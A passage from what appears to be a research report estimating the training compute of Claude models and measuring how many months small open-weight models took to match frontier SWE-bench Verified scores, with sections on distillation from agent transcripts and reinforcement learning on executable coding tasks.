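| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Reported cost | Low-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other large models | Speculative |

The list grades estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative, so "low-precision" presumably corresponds to the 10× band.

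To estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute, Epoch collected the scores of models whose training compute is known on exam-question tests such as MMLU and GPQA. It kept only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably more efficient than Llama 3. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute and found the compute at which the curve reached Claude's score. It then took the median of these estimates.

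Epoch checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25. It did much worse on DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, giving 4.6 × 10^24.

Epoch estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute from its reported cost. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick as saying Anthropic told him that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. From this, Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and took a value near the middle on a logarithmic scale.

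The other two figures are little more than informed guesses. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4, a larger model, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A 31× band around the estimate for Opus 4 would run from 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The top of that band isn't credible for a model from 2025, because the largest training run known to Epoch, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

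The training compute of newer Claude models is no easier to estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied with Qwen3.6-27B in Vals AI's tests. If Anthropic spent about as much compute on it as on Sonnet 4, the estimate is again 5 × 10^25, with an uncertainty range of at least 31×. We can't assume that a later model used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model.

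### The circularity problem

An estimate that comes from benchmark scores can't be used to measure how much compute a benchmark score requires. Suppose that f is the fitted curve, so that a typical model trained with compute C scores f(C). If a frontier model scores S, its estimated compute is the value at which the curve reaches S, or f⁻¹(S). If a small model then reaches the same score with compute C_L, the apparent saving is

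f⁻¹(S) / C_L

This ratio compares the small model with a typical model from the group that Epoch used to fit the curve, so it doesn't depend on how much compute the frontier model used. If Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a third of the compute that Epoch estimates, the scores and the estimate would have been the same, and we would have overstated the saving by a factor of three.

If a later model had matched DeepSeek-V2's scores with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the true saving would have been twofold, but the compute inferred from DeepSeek-V2's scores would have made it look ninefold. The method tends to overstate the compute of any frontier model that was unusually efficient for its time, and therefore the saving made by later models. Epoch declined to use it on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released that model later than the others, so better algorithms would have made its compute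 look larger than it was.

Epoch AI inferred its estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly from the model's scores on general tests. Because general and coding scores tend to rise together, using this estimate to study how coding scores relate to compute is still partly circular, though less so than if it came from coding tests. Epoch advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute, so the figure is unusable here unless separate evidence supports it.

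There is some. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the model cost "a few $10M's to train" (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between compute and cost with a formula that we can turn round:

C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

These estimates assume the H100's 16-bit speed and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A cost of $30 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The low estimate is 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP, from a cost of $20 million at $3 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation. The high estimate is 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, from a cost of $50 million at $1.50 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation.

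Epoch's figure falls inside this range, so the cost supports it. But 2.1 × 10^25, with a band of about 3×, is better for measuring a catch-up rate because it doesn't depend on the model's scores. This estimate is still uncertain, since Anthropic may have used other chips and "a few" is vague. Amodei also had a reason to present Claude's cost as modest, because he was arguing that DeepSeek's low costs were unremarkable. Anthropic described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nearly the same words, so on this evidence the two models took about the same amount of compute.

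### What belongs in the total

Using any of these formulas requires deciding which operations to count. The most detailed official guidance is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which developers use to determine whether a model has crossed the EU's threshold. Developers may count operations or chip time, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must generally include all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

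Training compute includes the compute used to train the base model beneath a fine-tune. If it were left out, Qwen3-Coder-Next would appear to have used only the 0.5 × 10^23 FLOP of its later training, a sixth of the real total. Leaving it out would also make a compute cap easy to evade, because a developer could split one large run into stages and present each as a separate, smaller run. Epoch also counts base models, although it records fine-tuning compute separately.

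Reinforcement learning also counts toward the total, but the rule of six operations covers only part of it. The model first writes its attempts, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and training on them takes another 6. If a developer put a 27-billion-parameter model through a trillion tokens of this, it would add 8 × (27 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 4% of the estimate for pre-training.

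Post-training may account for a much larger share of training compute in recent frontier models. According to Epoch AI, it typically added only about 1% until new methods for training reasoning models appeared around September 2024. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months, but doubted that this pace could last much more than a year. An estimate based on pre-training alone is therefore less reliable for a model from 2026 than for one from 2024. Chip-hours are also harder to convert to compute, since Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training.

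C(S, t) is the compute of the run that produced the model. It excludes failed runs and experiments because a competitor who learns what worked doesn't have to repeat the failures. Developers do spend a great deal on this other work. Denain and Wu find that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The European Commission also excludes experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something. But if a developer resumes training from an interrupted run, the earlier part counts, because its results are in the model's parameters.

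The teacher model in distillation is the hardest case. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute the teacher used to generate training data for the new model, unless that data is publicly available. If a teacher writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Qwen3-Coder-Next shows how much this matters. Its main teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, a sparse model with 35 billion active parameters, which rewrote web pages, wrote questions and answers, and produced logs of agents at work. For the totals below, we assume that Alibaba trained this teacher on 15 trillion tokens, the same number it used for the student's base model.

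| What is counted | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Student, including its base model | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Teacher, on the assumed 15 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Both | 3.5 × 10^24 |

Including the teacher's training compute raises the total 11-fold. The increase would be about sixfold if the teacher was trained on half as many tokens, and about 25-fold if it was trained on 36 trillion, as Qwen3 was. Generating data with the teacher also takes compute. Each trillion tokens would take 2 × (35 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 0.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the student's own total. The figure of 3.2 × 10^23 leaves this out because the number of tokens the teacher generated is unknown, so it is probably somewhat low.

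One argument against adding a teacher's full training compute to each student's total is that a teacher can serve many students, so the same operations would be counted repeatedly. Another is that anyone who downloads an existing teacher can use it without repeating its training. The argument for including it is that much of a student's score may come from its teacher, and a cap that had prevented the teacher's training might have prevented that score as well. Under the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, for example, the student in the table would be legal and its teacher would not.

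The most workable rule is to leave the teacher's training compute out of the main figure and report it separately wherever the teacher is known. The main figure then follows the Commission's definition and can be compared with a legal threshold. The separate figure shows whether the student could have existed if a cap had already been in force when its teacher was trained. That depends on the largest training run the student relied on rather than the sum of the runs, because a cap applies to each run separately. Treating a base model differently from a teacher is partly a convention, since both can be downloaded and reused, but the student's parameters start from the base model's.

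The Qwen team trained specialised copies of Qwen3-Coder-Next for web development, software engineering and other work, then distilled them into a single model. The Commission's exclusion of a teacher's training compute applies even when the teacher is a version of the same model, so a developer could run all its reinforcement learning on copies, distil the results back and leave that compute out of the total. It makes more sense to treat such copies as an exception and count their training, because the developer made them only to produce the final model.

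Including the compute used to train a teacher model can affect the two models in a matched pair differently. According to Amodei, no larger or more expensive model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its total is the same either way. The total for a small open model that learned from a much larger teacher can be about ten times lower if the teacher's compute is left out.

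## Which frontier scores small open models later matched, and when

Small open models have matched frontier scores on SWE-bench Verified at every level up to about 77%, usually seven to eleven months after the frontier model came out. They have probably matched 81% too. The table uses public release dates and scores from one attempt per task. The compute ratio is the frontier model's estimated training compute divided by the later model's, rounded to one significant figure.

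| Frontier model | Score | Later open model | Score | Lag (months) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024 | 49.0 | Devstral Small 1.1, Jul 2025 | 53.6 | 8.6 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024 | 49.0 | gpt-oss-20b, Aug 2025 | 60.7 | 9.4 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | 62.3 | KAT-Dev-32B, Sep 2025 | 62.4 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | 62.3 | Devstral Small 2, Dec 2025 | 68.0 | 9.5 | 20 |
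| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 72.7 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Apr 2026 | 73.4 | 10.8 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | 76.0 | Qwen3.6-27B, Apr 2026 | 77.2 | 6.7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 80.9 | Qwen3.8-27B, Aug 2026 (provisional) | 86.0 | 8.6 | no estimate |
| **Larger sparse models** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 72.7 | GLM-4.7, Dec 2025 | 74.2 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | 62.3 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, Feb 2026 | 70.6 | 11.3 | 70 |

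The first two levels have two rows each, one for the first small model to reach the score and one for the later small model that reached it with the least compute.

The lags are much more reliable than the ratios. The ratios assume 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on what Anthropic said about their cost, and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which is little more than a guess. If the compute estimates for the two models in a pair are each independently uncertain by a factor of 3, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. If the frontier model's estimate is instead uncertain by a factor of 31, as for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 37.

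### The 49% level

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. It scored 49%, beating the previous best of 45%, and other frontier models soon scored about the same. The newsletter Towards AI lists OpenAI's o1 at 48.9% and o3-mini at 49.3%.

Mistral AI came close in May 2025 with Devstral Small, a dense 24-billion-parameter model built for coding agents, which scored 46.8%. Version 1.1 passed the mark in July with 53.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B followed three weeks later with about 52%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed on 5 August. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)*, a list of published results, lists gpt-oss-20b at 60.7%.

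Devstral Small builds on Mistral Small 3.1. Epoch AI estimates that training the previous version, Mistral Small 3, took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 18 times as much. Counting Mistral's later training for coding would lower that ratio somewhat. Training gpt-oss-20b took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated from its chip time, which is a quarter of the figure used here for Devstral.

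Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss-20b have the best compute evidence of any pair in the table, because both estimates start from something the developer disclosed. Even so, the compute ratio of 70 could be anywhere from 15 to 330. Epoch AI puts the larger gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 60% more than the same chip-time method gives with 40% utilisation. If gpt-oss-20b also took 60% more compute than estimated, the ratio would drop to about 40. Epoch has estimated compute for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for the October upgrade, and any extra training between them would raise the ratio.

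### The 62% level

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, four months after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Towards AI, it scored 62.3% without its extended reasoning mode, and 70.3% on a subset of the tasks with a more elaborate scaffold.

It was the first released model at this level, but OpenAI had already reported a higher score, 71.7%, in December 2024 for o3, which it didn't release until April 2025. The coding-tool company ForgeCode lists o3 at 69.1% in May 2025. Measuring the lag from OpenAI's announcement would add two months. The table uses release dates because developers of open-weight models also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't date those.

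KAT-Dev-32B, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reached 62.4% in September 2025, beating Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.1 points, or less than one task. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only 489 of the 500 tasks. If the model had failed the other 11, it would have scored 60.9%. On that basis, gpt-oss-20b had practically caught up in August, after just over five months. The first lead larger than chance would explain came in December, when Devstral Small 2 scored 68.0%, nine and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag.

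Meta's CWM came out in the same month as KAT-Dev-32B but did not match Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was over 8 points behind with one attempt per task, and its 65.8% with 16 attempts is below the 70.3% that Claude reached with extra help. Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash, a later sparse model with about 30 billion parameters, also fell short, scoring 59.2% in 2026.

KAT-Dev-32B matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score early, but it probably saved little compute. It builds on Qwen3-32B, which took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba trained it on all 36 trillion tokens. That puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute at about 3 times KAT-Dev-32B's, but the margin of error is larger than that, so we can't be sure that KAT-Dev-32B took less. The case for a saving at this score level rests on Devstral Small 2, which has the same 24-billion-parameter base as its predecessor, and on the near-tie with gpt-oss-20b.

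### The 72% level

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports 72.7% for Sonnet 4 and 72.5% for Opus 4, both released on 22 May. The scores cover all 500 tasks, in Anthropic's usual two-tool scaffold. Anthropic reported whichever setting scored higher, which for both models was without extended thinking, so its absence doesn't make the scores easier to match. ForgeCode lists OpenAI's codex-1 at 72.1%. Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests and had another model choose among the rest. No small open model has a published score under the same procedure.

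Qwen3.5-27B, released on 24 February 2026, scores 72.4% according to its model card. That beats codex-1 but is 0.3 points, or one or two tasks, short of Sonnet 4. If we count that as a tie, the lag is nine months. Under the strict rule, the lag is almost eleven months, because the first match came on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sparse model with 3 billion active parameters. *Does Qwen3.6‑35B‑A3B Really Outclass All AI Coding Models?* gives that model's score as 73.4%. The release dates come from Qwen's release log on GitHub.

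The choice between these two models hardly changes the lag, but it changes the compute ratio ninefold. If Alibaba trained both on 36 trillion tokens, the dense model took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the sparse one

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The ratios to Sonnet 4 are then about 9 and 77. The estimate of Sonnet 4's compute is so uncertain that a ratio of 9 doesn't by itself rule out that the two models took equal compute. But for that to be true, Anthropic must have trained Sonnet 4 with well under half the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which seems unlikely.

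A comparison within Alibaba's own models avoids the guess about Claude. Alibaba released three Qwen3.5 models on the same day in February, and they scored as follows:

| Model | Active parameters | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 69.2 |

In February, the sparsest model scored 3.2 points below the dense Qwen3.5-27B. Just over seven weeks later, its successor scored a point above Qwen3.5-27B with a ninth of the active parameters. We don't know how many tokens Alibaba used to train either generation, and the successor's total compute may include what was used to train its predecessor. But the successor would have needed nine times as many tokens as Qwen3.5-27B to use as much training compute.

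### The larger sparse models

A compute cap limits operations regardless of how many parameters a model has, so the record should also include two models too large to count as small open models.

Z.ai's GLM-4.7, which has several hundred billion parameters, came out on 22 December 2025. It scored 74.2% in the Qwen team's tests with SWE-agent, matching Sonnet 4 two months before Qwen3.5-27B came close. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Qwen3.5-27B. Small models at this level fit on cheaper hardware, but for the first few months they did not reduce the training compute needed to reach it.

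Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, came out in early February 2026. It scored 70.6% with an estimated 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. That is about an eighteenth of the estimate for Qwen3.5-27B, which came out a few weeks later and scored less than 2 points higher. The table pairs Qwen3-Coder-Next with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it scored 2.1 points below Sonnet 4. That gap could be due to chance, and if we counted it as a tie, the compute ratio to Sonnet 4 would be about 160.

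Total parameter counts can be a misleading guide to training compute. Alibaba's Qwen promoted Qwen3.6-27B as better at coding than Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 15 times as many parameters that Alibaba had released nine weeks earlier. The smaller model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (77.2% to 76.2%), the corrected SWE-bench Pro (53.5% to 50.9%) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (59.3% to 52.5%). But the larger model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, while the smaller one uses all 27 billion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the smaller model took 1.6 times as much training compute.

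### The 77% and 81% levels

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025 and Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April 2026. They tied in Vals AI's shared scaffold, which makes this the most convincing match in the table. It also has the shortest lag, under seven months. The compute ratio of 9 is weak for the same reason as at the 72% level.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed on 24 November 2025. The website Brain Drip and JLW Newsletter's *The Four-Point Gap* (2026) both give its score as 80.9%. Qwen3.6-27B scored nearly 4 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August 2026, probably scores higher than Opus 4.5, but the evidence comes from two different testers. Alibaba published no SWE-bench Verified score for the model. Vals AI measured it at 86.0% in mini-SWE-agent, and the Qwen team had earlier measured Opus 4.5 at 77.8% in the same scaffold.

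A lead of 8 points is too large to be due to chance, and small differences between testers are unlikely to explain it. But at a score this high, memorised solutions might explain part of it, so the match, with a lag of 8.6 months, is provisional. The compute ratio can't be calculated because Epoch AI lists the training compute of Opus 4.5 as unknown.

No small open model has validly matched a frontier score above this level. Qwen3.8-27B passed GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified less than four months after GPT-5.5 came out, but it is too far behind on DeepSWE for that to count as a match. Claude Opus 5 is 11 points ahead of the best small open model in this record.

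### Where small open models stand now

Qwen3.8-27B scores highest among the small open models compared here. Its model card also gives results for Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. The Qwen team tested all three models below on its corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, using the same scaffold.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro (corrected) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 73.0 |
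| Qwen3.6-27B | 53.5 | 63.4 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 51.2 | 51.7 |

Alibaba made every small open model that matched a frontier score in 2026. If its training data happened to suit SWE-bench Verified unusually well, those matches would all be dated too early, and no other developer's small model is close enough to serve as a check. The nearest, Muse Glimmer-30B, is about level with Qwen3.6-27B on one benchmark and almost 12 points behind on the other.

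The best-known open-weight releases since August are far too large to count as small. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a flagship model that competes with the largest closed ones. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a two-month lull before Kimi K3.1 Pro in which Chinese companies released lighter "Flash" models that were fast and cheap but attracted little notice. One of those could have outscored Qwen3.8-27B, so Qwen3.8-27B's scores are a minimum for what small open models could do by December 2026.

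### The record on newer benchmarks

No small open model has yet been shown to match a frontier score on SWE-bench Pro. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 42.7% on the original tasks using SWE-agent, close enough to call a tie with the 43.6% scored by the best model Deng and colleagues tested in 2025, but the two results come from separate tests. Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't count because the two models were scored on different versions of the tasks.

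On Terminal-Bench, small open models are gaining quickly but have not caught the frontier model in Alibaba's table. Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6% on version 2.0 in February 2026, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5 mini, a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5 released in August 2025. The two nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified, at 72.4% and 72.0%, so this is an unusual case in which the open model compares better on the newer benchmark.

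Opus 4.6's score is harder to match. Six months after Opus 4.6 came out, Qwen3.8-27B was still 5.2 points behind it on version 2.1, or about five tasks if that version kept the 89 tasks of version 2.0. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter models gained 9.6 points on this benchmark between April and August. At that pace, a small open model would have matched Opus 4.6 in mid-October, about eight months after its release, which would fit the lags on SWE-bench Verified. That date is extrapolated from two models, and no published score confirms it.

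DeepSWE provides the clearest evidence that a small open model has recently matched frontier scores, because models can't have memorised its solutions. Qwen3.8-27B beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified. Those two models came out in mid-February 2026, so a small open model overtook them within six months. The DeepSWE scores come from different scaffolds, but that could explain some of the 12-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 without erasing it. GPT-5.4 is only two weeks newer and is still about 10 points ahead, so the lag depends heavily on which frontier model we choose.

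### How far open-weight models of any size trail the frontier

Larger open-weight models trail by less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using a general index of AI ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, the lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public.

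| Open-weight model | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The average of these five is 107 days, or three and a half months. Epoch AI gets a similar result from its own index of general ability, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in score is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

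Raschka's lags are not directly comparable with those in the table of matches, because he starts from the open model's score and the table starts from the frontier model's. A new open model usually overshoots the frontier score it is paired with, which makes the table's lags longer. gpt-oss-20b, for example, came nine months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its own score of 60.7% was one that the frontier had first reached only five months earlier. Raschka's method gives these lags for small open models on SWE-bench Verified:

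| Small open model | First frontier model at its score | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.3 |
| Devstral Small 2 | o3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (by the tie in Vals AI's tests) | 6.7 |

The average lag is just over seven months, about twice that of the large open-weight models. The comparison is rough because one set of lags comes from a general index and the other from a single coding benchmark, but the pattern is similar on SWE-bench Verified alone. Brain Drip reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model with 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, scored 80.2% in February 2026. This was within a point of Opus 4.5's score and came less than three months after it. The first small open model to reach this level came about six months after MiniMax M2.5. These lags are also consistent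 with Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

The lag varies with the ability tested. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, 佘 reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, released only a month earlier. Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, which draws on many of the same skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts that gap at six to seven months in October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

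A lag also grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. On Artificial Analysis's other index, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it was 3 points behind the best closed model in October. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a gap of 11 to 12 points by early December, although changes to the tests in that index may account for some of the difference. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, was six months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, and unless a newer small model has overtaken it, that lag had grown to nearly ten months by early December.

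All the lags on SWE-bench Verified may be too short because the benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models trail by four to six months on nine public benchmarks but by eight to ten on eight private ones, whose tasks developers can't see. If public benchmarks also understate the lag of small open models by four months, their real lag in coding ability is closer to eleven to fifteen months than to the seven to eleven in the table. The DeepSWE results suggest a smaller correction for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and a larger one for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

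## Why less training compute was enough

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solves 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it can process only about 32,000 tokens of its attempt at a time. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) raised that score to 49.5% with $2,000 of further training.

Qwen3-32B had evidently gained much of the knowledge it needed in pre-training, and a little training on agent tasks let it use that knowledge. Such training is one reason later models could match frontier scores with less training compute. Developers also found better pre-training data, built sparser models and let models work longer on each task.

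### Learning from a stronger model's transcripts

A transcript records an agent's whole attempt at a task, including its reasoning, its commands and their output. Fine-tuning on transcripts trains a model to predict what a stronger agent did at each step, so it is a form of distillation. To collect transcripts, developers need thousands of tasks with tests, which were scarce until 2025. In the SWE-bench method, developers start from a real fix and rebuild the old version of the software around it. This takes a lot of manual work, and most fixes don't come with suitable tests.

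In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order, getting each project to run first and then adding bugs. An agent installed the project and ran its tests, and a person checked the result. To create bugs, the team had a language model rewrite functions, used a program to make mechanical changes such as deleting a condition, had a language model undo old pull requests, and combined small bugs into larger ones. They kept a bug only if it broke at least one test that had passed before, and a language model wrote a bug report for each. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, none of them in SWE-bench, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work.

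Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successes per task, because training on too many solutions to easy tasks made the student model worse. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the remaining 5,016 transcripts raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 points, to 40.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the same scaffold.

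Training on artificial bugs worked almost as well as training on real ones. The team trained a smaller model separately on 507 transcripts from each source. It solved 9.2% of the benchmark after training on reversed pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after mechanical changes. These differences are well within the margin of error.

Shen and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, found that they could do without tests altogether. They pointed a teacher model at a randomly chosen function and told it, vaguely, that there was a certain type of problem nearby. The teacher made some change to the code and then wrote a description of it in the style of a pull request. In a second attempt, the teacher saw only the description and tried to reproduce the change. The team scored the second attempt by its overlap with the first:

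r = (lines of the first change that reappear in the second) / (lines in the first change)

Shen and colleagues had planned to use r to select good transcripts, but with up to 7,400 transcripts, students trained on unchecked attempts did as well as students trained only on exact reproductions. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong attempt demonstrates useful skills, such as turning a request into an edit.

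The $2,000 paid for 40 GPU-days, which covered both generating the transcripts and training on them. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to

40 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The additional training doubled the score but used about a five-thousandth of the 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for Qwen3-32B itself.

Later projects mostly increased the supply of tasks and transcripts. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes using an agent to set up the software environments, which had been the slowest manual step. It reports planting about 140,000 bugs in 77 repositories and keeping 60,000 tasks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports 100,000 tasks from 5,200 real repositories, and 71,000 transcripts that DeepSeek-V3.2 produced on a quarter of the tasks. The transcripts contain about 3.5 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the text in Qwen3's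 pre-training data. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) used more than 200,000 transcripts in nine programming languages to train models that reached 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

In all these methods, the student is trained only on situations the teacher got into, so it has no example to follow once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made. *SWE-OPD* (2026) addresses this by having the student make the attempts and the teacher score the tokens the student chose. Training then makes the student more likely to choose tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability. This improved two open-weight models on three versions of SWE-bench. It still worked when the teacher scored only one initial batch of attempts, which takes much less compute than scoring new attempts throughout training.

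### Reinforcement learning on executable tasks

Reinforcement learning can use the same tasks without a teacher. The model works in an isolated copy of the project and earns a reward if its change passes the tests. After each round of training, the updated model tries again. Because the model learns from its own successes, what it can learn isn't limited by another model's ability.

DeepSWE-Preview, a 2025 model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, was trained in this way from Qwen3-32B, without a teacher. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 42.2% under the same 32,000-token limit, which is a gain of 17.8 points. Another team trained SkyRL-Agent in the same way from the same base, and it scored 39.4%.

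Reinforcement learning works poorly if the model starts out too weak. A model that solves one task in a hundred has few successes to learn from. Shen and colleagues list a reinforcement-learning model based on the much smaller Qwen3-8B at only 9.4%, whereas the same base model scored 31.7% after fine-tuning on their own transcripts. Many developers therefore fine-tune on transcripts first and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

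The Qwen team did this with Qwen3-Coder-Next, on a far larger scale than the academic projects. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team built about 808,000 tasks from real pull requests in nearly 53,000 repositories and another 852,000 from planted bugs. For reinforcement learning, it estimated how often the model already solved each task and removed the ones that were too easy. It rewarded attempts that completed the task and subtracted penalties for running out of turns and for commands in the wrong format.

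As training went on, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose and its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130. The finished model also outscored Qwen3-Next, the general model built on the same base, on tests that don't involve repairing repositories. Its rating on competitive-programming problems was 2,100, compared with 1,875 for Qwen3-Next, and its score on a code-editing test was 66.2%, compared with 52.9%. These gains come from all the later training, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

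Reinforcement learning takes more compute than imitation, but still little compared with pre-training. Shen and colleagues calculate that their method matches SkyRL-Agent at a twenty-sixth of the cost. Since they needed no more than 40 GPU-days, SkyRL-Agent's training would have taken at most about 1,040. At the same speed, that is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of the estimate for Qwen3-32B. Estimates for recent frontier models suggest that large companies may use a far greater share of their training compute on this stage.

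### Better pre-training data

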